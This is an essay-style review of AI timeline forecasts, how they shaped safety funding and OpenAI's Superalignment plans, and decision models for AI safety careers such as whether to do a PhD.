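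When the new model came out, newspapers reported a dramatic delay in the forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says the group had moved its date for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old modal year with a figure from running the new model with each setting at Lifland's median estimate, which can give a different date from the median of many simulations. Some stories attributed the figure to Kokotajlo, whose own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years.

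The newspapers were only partly to blame. The Irish Examiner told readers that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected a later date. The AI Futures Project admits that it did not display its old medians or its new modal year very prominently.

By April the medians were moving earlier again. A funder who switched to slower research because of the January headlines would have misread them, and would have had a reason to switch back three months later. Most grants last longer than that, so a plan that ignores some revisions may be sensible. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly less likely than not, and rejects both plans that assume more time than that and plans with no fallback if the crucial events come later.

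### Whether the group's advice followed its forecasts

In its November update, the group urges AI companies to pause together and governments to negotiate an international agreement. This advice predates the new forecast. For the agreement, the update links to *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group had published by August, when most of its median forecast dates were later. The group had also proposed ways for the United States to slow the most advanced AI development. The new forecast made the advice more urgent, and the group hurried the update out with a warning that it might contain modelling errors.

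The record counts somewhat against the suspicion that people who want a pause will find reasons to expect AI soon. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025, even though this weakened the case for urgency and brought them embarrassing headlines. They also published checks of their own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. Such records are good evidence of what people said they believed and when. They can rule out a forecast as the original reason for a plan that already existed, but they can't show whether supporters of a later plan would have adopted it without the forecast.

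### OpenAI's four-year promise

Companies also set dates for their own work. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a very large scale to do the rest of the work. The July 2027 deadline was tied to OpenAI's forecast that superintelligence might arrive within the decade.

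The team published an early result in December 2023 on whether people could supervise an AI that understood a task better than they did. The researchers used a model at about the level of GPT-2 in place of the human supervisors and trained GPT-4 on its answers, many of which were wrong. When they used a method that encouraged GPT-4 to favour its own answers when they differed from the weaker model's, GPT-4 performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was better than its supervisor but still short of its full ability.

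In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never gave the team the promised 20% and repeatedly turned down its requests.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have become less generous as the company's computing power grew, because the 20% applied only to what had been secured by July 2023. If the company later had five times as much, the same amount would have been 4% of the total. A plan's date and budget can thus stay the same while its share of the organisation's resources shrinks.

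Much of the research continued elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead work on the same problems, including supervision by weaker models and automated alignment research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment work, followed him to Anthropic in August. Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI published the team's work on sparse autoencoders in June 2024, after the team had dissolved.

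OpenAI abandoned the arrangement ten months into a four-year plan, so nobody learned whether four years would have been enough. Leike blamed the company's priorities and did not say that anyone's forecast had changed. An organisation can therefore drop a dated plan without its assumptions failing, and researchers can continue the agenda at a new employer, as Leike did after it ended at OpenAI in 2024. A history based only on OpenAI's organisation chart would miss that continuation.

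### Dates for automated research

OpenAI later returned to the idea of automated researchers, with a broader purpose. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced internal goals of having an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might "totally fail" at this. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second.

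"Intern" is a loose standard, and OpenAI both set the goal and judged the result. It later reported that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours. Whether that matches a human intern depends on how much help the intern gets and how serious the failures are. The agents' success rate had doubled since March, so it is clearer that they improved than when they reached the level of an intern.

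A company's target differs from an outsider's forecast because the company can spend money to meet its target. OpenAI can assign more staff and chips to automated research if it falls behind, much as carmakers hoped to bring about the hydrogen cars they had promised for 2004. A target met on time is therefore evidence of effort as well as foresight. A company's ambitions can also affect the independent forecasts that people use to judge it. The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to the fact that some AI company researchers expect to automate their work soon. If none of them did, that would be a good reason to doubt that it will happen soon.

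### Why safety funding can rise without a new forecast

If changed forecasts drive safety budgets, some funder's documents should contain an old date, a new date and a decision based on the change. None of the funding announcements or strategy documents from Coefficient Giving and MIRI discussed so far contains all three. Coefficient Giving mentions shorter timelines but gives no earlier date, and MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations as much because the research was slow as because AI was advancing quickly. Two organisations are also far too few to show how funders in general behave. The FTX Future Fund went bankrupt before anyone could see whether its prize competition would change its grants.

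Coefficient Giving has sped up its global health funding in a similar way, which is rough evidence that shorter AI timelines were not the main reason for its sixfold increase in AI safety funding. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that the organisation raised its 2026 commitment to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July, then added $3.5 billion for the next two years, more than half of it for malaria. Reid gives three reasons, none of which involves a date for AI: Moskovitz and Tuna want to give faster, other donors will probably bring much more money soon, and charities need time to grow.

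The donors' wealth may also explain part of the growth in safety funding. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next large increase to AI companies going public, since employees and early investors can give away far more once they can sell their shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and another major donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also have much of their wealth tied to AI's success.

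Suppose a donor has $10 billion, with 80% of it in AI companies, and gives 5% a year, or $500 million, to AI safety. If AI shares lose 80% of their value, the donor has $3.6 billion left, and 5% of that is $180 million. Safety funding falls by nearly two-thirds even if the donor ignores forecasts. Rapid AI progress would tend to increase funding by raising share prices at the same time as it shortens timelines.

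Chen raises the possibility of such a crash within two years. A commenter on the questions suggests it might do little harm, because safety funding would be worth much less in that world. This would be true of work that is urgent only if AGI is near. But slow theoretical research would become more valuable if AGI were further away, so a crash could cut its funding just when it had the time it needed.

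A funder's choice of projects is therefore better evidence of its response to a forecast than its total spending. A donor who became richer but kept the same beliefs would probably fund more of everything, while one who came to expect AGI sooner should move money from research that needs ten years to research that could finish in two, whether or not total spending grew. Funders could make their response much easier to check by writing down in advance which grants they would stop or start if their median AGI forecast moved by five years.

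## Models: choosing careers and grants when the date is uncertain

A funder specifying in advance how a new forecast would change its grants and a student choosing between a job and a doctorate both need a way to use uncertain dates to make decisions. The usual method is to list possible dates, estimate what each plan would achieve if each date were right, and average the results, giving more weight to more likely dates. Committing to one expected future is reasonable if the plan that suits it also does best on average. That future need not be the most likely one, because a plan can achieve enough in an unlikely future to make up for failing in the others.

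### Working now or training first

In a hypothetical example, someone can start AI safety research now and produce one unit of useful work a year, or they can train for four years, produce nothing in that time, and then produce two units a year. Only work done before AGI arrives counts.

If AGI is T years away, starting now yields T units and training first yields 2 × (T − 4), or nothing if T is less than four. The plans are equal at T = 8, when each yields 8 units.

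Now suppose AGI is equally likely to be 4 or 12 years away. Starting now yields 4 or 12 units, and training first yields 0 or 16. Both plans average 8, but training first has a 50% chance of yielding nothing.

The model can also include a 30% chance that a new AI architecture halves the value of the specialised training. If AGI is 12 years away, training now then yields 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 8 = 13.6 units on average. It still yields nothing if AGI is four years away, so the overall average falls to 6.8 and starting now is better. This assumes that someone who starts now can adapt on the job. If the new architecture halved that person's output too, both plans would average 6.8.

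The 30% may also be too low, because it matters only if AGI comes late, and a new architecture is more likely in that case. At 60%, the average for training falls to 5.6.

Changing one other input can reverse the choice again:

| Change to the example with a 30% architecture risk | Start now | Train first |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 6.8 |
| Training raises output to 2.5 units a year instead of 2 | 8 | 8.5 |
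| Training takes three years instead of four | 8 | 8.5 |
| The later date is 16 years away instead of 12 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Work stays useful for four years after AGI arrives | 12 | 13.6 |

Few people know any of these inputs accurately enough to rule out such changes. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which inputs matter than for making the choice.

### Whether to act as if time is short

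Some people argue for giving early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify. Few people work on AI safety now, so each one adds more. An early arrival would probably be more dangerous, because governments would have had less time to prepare. Researchers can also aim their work better at an early arrival, since they have a good idea which companies and methods would be involved.

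Many valuable projects take years. *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) lists founding a research field, writing a book and rising through a government, among others. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

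Ord's own examples are encouraging. More than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities. But Ord picked his examples after their outcomes were known, so survivorship bias is a problem here too.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, examines the question more systematically. "Leverage" here means how much good a plan would do if a given timeline proved correct, regardless of how likely that timeline is. They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

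They accept that work on short timelines is more neglected. But longer timelines give people time to train researchers, build organisations and understand the problem better. They put the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, the community's resources would grow two- to sixfold.

They also point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Each estimated the chances of avoiding several other disasters, such as a dictatorship or a devastating war, and multiplied them together. Taylor's result was 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill's was 0.044 and 0.068. Preventing a takeover would therefore be worth 29% more in 2035 by Taylor's estimates and 54% more by MacAskill's. Reducing the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3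 to 1.5 points in 2027.

Both scored 2045 lower than 2035, mainly because they think authoritarian governments would have more influence by then. (Taylor's published probabilities multiply to 0.16 for 2045, not the 0.14 in the note, but this doesn't change the order.) They admit that 2027 might have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day. The numbers are therefore much less important than the point that a plan's value depends on what else goes right.

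Forethought's note gives different people different advice:

- Experienced people who can work on preventing a takeover immediately should probably focus on short timelines.
- Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.
- People trying to improve the future in other ways should tentatively focus on dates around 2045, when a takeover seems less likely to make their work irrelevant.

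A young researcher's influence could rise or fall by 2045. They will probably be more senior, but the safety community may have lost its close ties to the leading developers, especially if governments or Chinese companies are in charge.

The blog Multiplier uses a two-year master's degree in public policy to show how much a career decision depends on leverage. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028 and make someone 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the student gives up two of seven working years and is 40% more effective in the other five, so they get exactly as much done as they would have without the degree.

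The post then replaces the single date with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will happen: 15% before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036, and 40% later. The student misses the first 15 points but gains 40% of the next 45, or 18 points, so the degree is slightly better than going straight to work.

Finally, the post assumes that work before 2029 has three times as much leverage as later work. The student then loses the equivalent of 45 points and gains only 18, so the degree is clearly worse. Any multiplier above 1.2 would have reversed the choice. The figure of three comes from an internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and the post's author says it may be totally wrong.

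### The debate over doctorates

Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* starts from an early 2023 Metaculus forecast that gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived by the question's definition and a 41% chance that it was at least six years away. If work after AGI is worthless, work that starts after a six-year delay keeps 41/91, or 45%, of its value. A doctorate would have to multiply someone's impact by about 2.2 to make up for the delay.

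Lawsen thought even this exaggerated the loss from delay. Doctoral students do research, and people in other jobs also spend their first years learning. Some careers more or less require a doctorate, so skipping it means choosing a different career instead of starting the same one sooner. For a particular person, the difference between two careers can easily matter more than a delay.

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan recommend doctorates for people who want to set their own research agendas. Testing an idea can take six months, but a good supervisor can often see within minutes that it won't work, so a student who brings a new idea every week learns much faster than by testing each one. Companies usually give junior researchers an agenda to follow. A field that wants new agendas when an assumption fails may therefore need some people with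 doctoral training. But Gleave and colleagues estimate that a PhD takes about five years, which makes it a much worse choice for someone who expects transformative AI within five years than for someone who expects it in ten.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who quit one, argues that academics have too little computing power for much of the research on leading models and often don't know which problems are urgent inside AI companies. It claims that most academic papers have no practical effect. It adds that machine-learning employers care more about good work than degrees, and that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. A commenter replies that a doctorate is the easiest way for a new researcher to get funding, and that students can choose their problems strategically.

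A commenter on Lawsen's post thought the post understated the case for urgency. Some research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than 10 people working for ten years. The commenter agreed that moving a median forecast from 25 years to 20 would hardly matter, but thought the chance of AGI within ten years could matter a great deal.

A simple model supports this distinction. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and a 50% chance of arriving within m years. Ignoring retirement, someone who finishes four years of training before AGI arrives can then expect as many working years as someone who starts work today. The chance of finishing in time is (1/2)^(4/m), so training breaks even if it multiplies later output by 2^(4/m).

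| Median forecast for AGI | Increase in output needed to justify four years of training |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 12% |
| 20 years | 15% |
| 15 years | 20% |
| 6 years | 59% |
| 3 years | 152% |

The 15-year row matches the forecast of the Amsterdam student who was unsure about a doctorate. On that forecast, a doctorate could be worthwhile even if it helped only moderately. If the median were three years, it would be a poor choice for most people unless they could do useful research as students.

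Lawsen also considered what happens when people change their minds. Leaving a doctorate is easier than entering one, which favours starting it. But a student whose timelines shorten because AGI has arrived is too late to switch, whereas someone who took a job can still respond to news that AGI is further away. Lawsen was unsure which consideration was stronger.

In the worked example, the result depends on when the news comes. Without the architecture risk, both plans average 8 units, but if the date becomes clear after one year, both average 9.5. If AGI is 12 years away from the start, the worker can then train for four years and produce two units a year for the remaining seven. With the unit from the first year, that makes 15 instead of 12. If AGI is four years away from the start, the student can quit training after the first year and produce 3 units instead of none.

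If people learn nothing about the date until year four, when AGI either arrives or doesn't, the student can't react to an early arrival. The worker can start training if AGI is late, but spending four of the remaining eight years on training yields no more than continuing to work. Being able to react to a later date is therefore valuable only if people recognise slow progress early enough to benefit from training.

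The student's chance to quit may also be worth less in practice than in theory. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* describes students the author knows who should leave but stay, partly because leaving feels like failure. Before starting the doctorate, the author had planned to review it later, and found that this made it easier to quit. Planning a review is an easy protection against lock-in because the student does it before investing anything.

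### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours published its career guide *AI safety technical research* in 2023 and still had it on its website in August 2026. The guide says transformative AI is plausible by the end of the 2030s. Like Lawsen, who was an 80,000 Hours adviser, it holds that the choice of a doctorate doesn't depend much on timelines, because personal fit matters more.

80,000 Hours' more recent *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) is more urgent. It advises readers to check whether their actions match their own best guess about timelines and to consider plans that would produce results sooner. A reader can follow both pages if fit matters most, but the guide's argument that delay does little harm was stronger when AGI seemed further away.

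In an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, Benjamin Todd recommended planning for a date slightly later than the shortest plausible one. An established expert can concentrate on the short scenario. A student who might not graduate before 2029 can do little in that scenario, but might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much after ten years in government.

Todd describes the best date to aim for as the point where a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling leverage of the work, though strictly it is the point where the product of the two is greatest. If experience makes someone 30% more useful each year and leverage falls by 20% a year, waiting another year multiplies their impact by 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, so waiting is just worthwhile. Once experience adds only 15% a year, the product is 0.92 and waiting reduces their impact. A full calculation would also include the chance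 that AGI arrives first.

Training can also be short. Qureshi's (2026) summary of the interview lists steps for moving into AI work within months, such as taking a short course, asking people at target organisations how to become a strong candidate, and completing a project to show employers. With AGI four years away, three months of preparation would make up for the lost time if it raised later output by about 7%.

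### Spreading bets across the field

A person has to choose between starting work this year and spending the next five years on a doctorate. A funder can support one person on each path, and may have good reason to do so even if it thinks one date is much more likely than another.

Suppose 100 researchers can choose between urgent work, which helps only if AGI comes early, and slow work, which helps only if it comes late. Everyone agrees the chance of an early arrival is 70%. The first few people on a problem usually achieve more than the next few, so suppose the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. If all 100 do urgent work, the expected value is 0.7 × √100 = 7. If 16 do slow work instead, it is 0.7 × √84 + 0.3 × √16, or about 7.6.

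Researchers who ask only which future is likelier will all choose urgent work. They would choose better if they also considered how many others were doing the same, but this is hard to find out. Ord suspects that people working on AI safety are betting on an early arrival rather than only insuring against it, while governments do too little to prepare for one. Ord admits he does not know how the field divides its effort between short and long timelines.

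A commenter on Ord's post thinks most people should still focus on short timelines, partly because that work tends to be useful even if AGI comes late, while work that assumes a late arrival is less useful if AGI comes early. Another commenter thinks the field is badly prepared for short timelines despite all its urgent research, because too few people are trying to slow AI down. So a field can concentrate on one date and still have too narrow a range of plans for it.

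People who agree about the date can still provide some of the spread of work across early and later dates if they are in different positions. By Todd's reasoning, established researchers should concentrate on early dates and students on somewhat later ones. But students will learn to do urgent work if most supervisors are doing it.

Shared forecasts also work against spreading careers and grants across possible dates. The Multiplier post basically defers to Greenblatt on when AI will reach particular abilities. Todd relied partly on forecasters with good records and researchers at the leading companies. According to Ord, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reproduced Todd's illustrative probabilities because they were close to his own view. If people borrow estimates from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and one mistake can mislead them all. One commenter on Ord's post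 usually publishes estimates that give little weight to other people's opinions, to avoid "deference cascades".

Funding can narrow the range further. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, enough to support many different plans. But *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many of the funder's grantees depend on it so heavily that one programme officer's decision can determine whether they survive. A group preparing for a date that the officer finds implausible may have no other source of funding. A second large funder would reduce this risk, though by less if its staff relied on the same forecasts.

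### What the models leave out

Most of these calculations treat AGI as a deadline after which work is worthless. Lawsen doubts this, and Greenblatt's estimates put 40% of the important decisions after 2036. If people can still influence those decisions, the case for training is stronger than in the first worked example.

The models also assume that a person's work doesn't affect the date. 80,000 Hours warns that people often gain experience in jobs that make AI more capable, which might do harm. If those jobs bring AGI closer, they leave everyone else with less time.

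Four years of doctoral training also give a student new colleagues and a new sense of which problems matter, and may change how the student judges evidence about timelines. Someone who does switch will probably have less impact at first, judging by the publication records of scientists who changed subject. A plan that relies on switching later should account for this initial loss of impact.

Finally, people can choose inputs that support what they have already done. Adam Gleave took a doctorate and recommends one, while *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who quit. The Multiplier post is by someone on leave from a master's degree who will probably not go back. Each may have chosen well and then explained why, but they could have used a model with this many uncertain inputs to justify the opposite choice. A student could guard against this by asking someone who chose differently to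 fill in the numbers.
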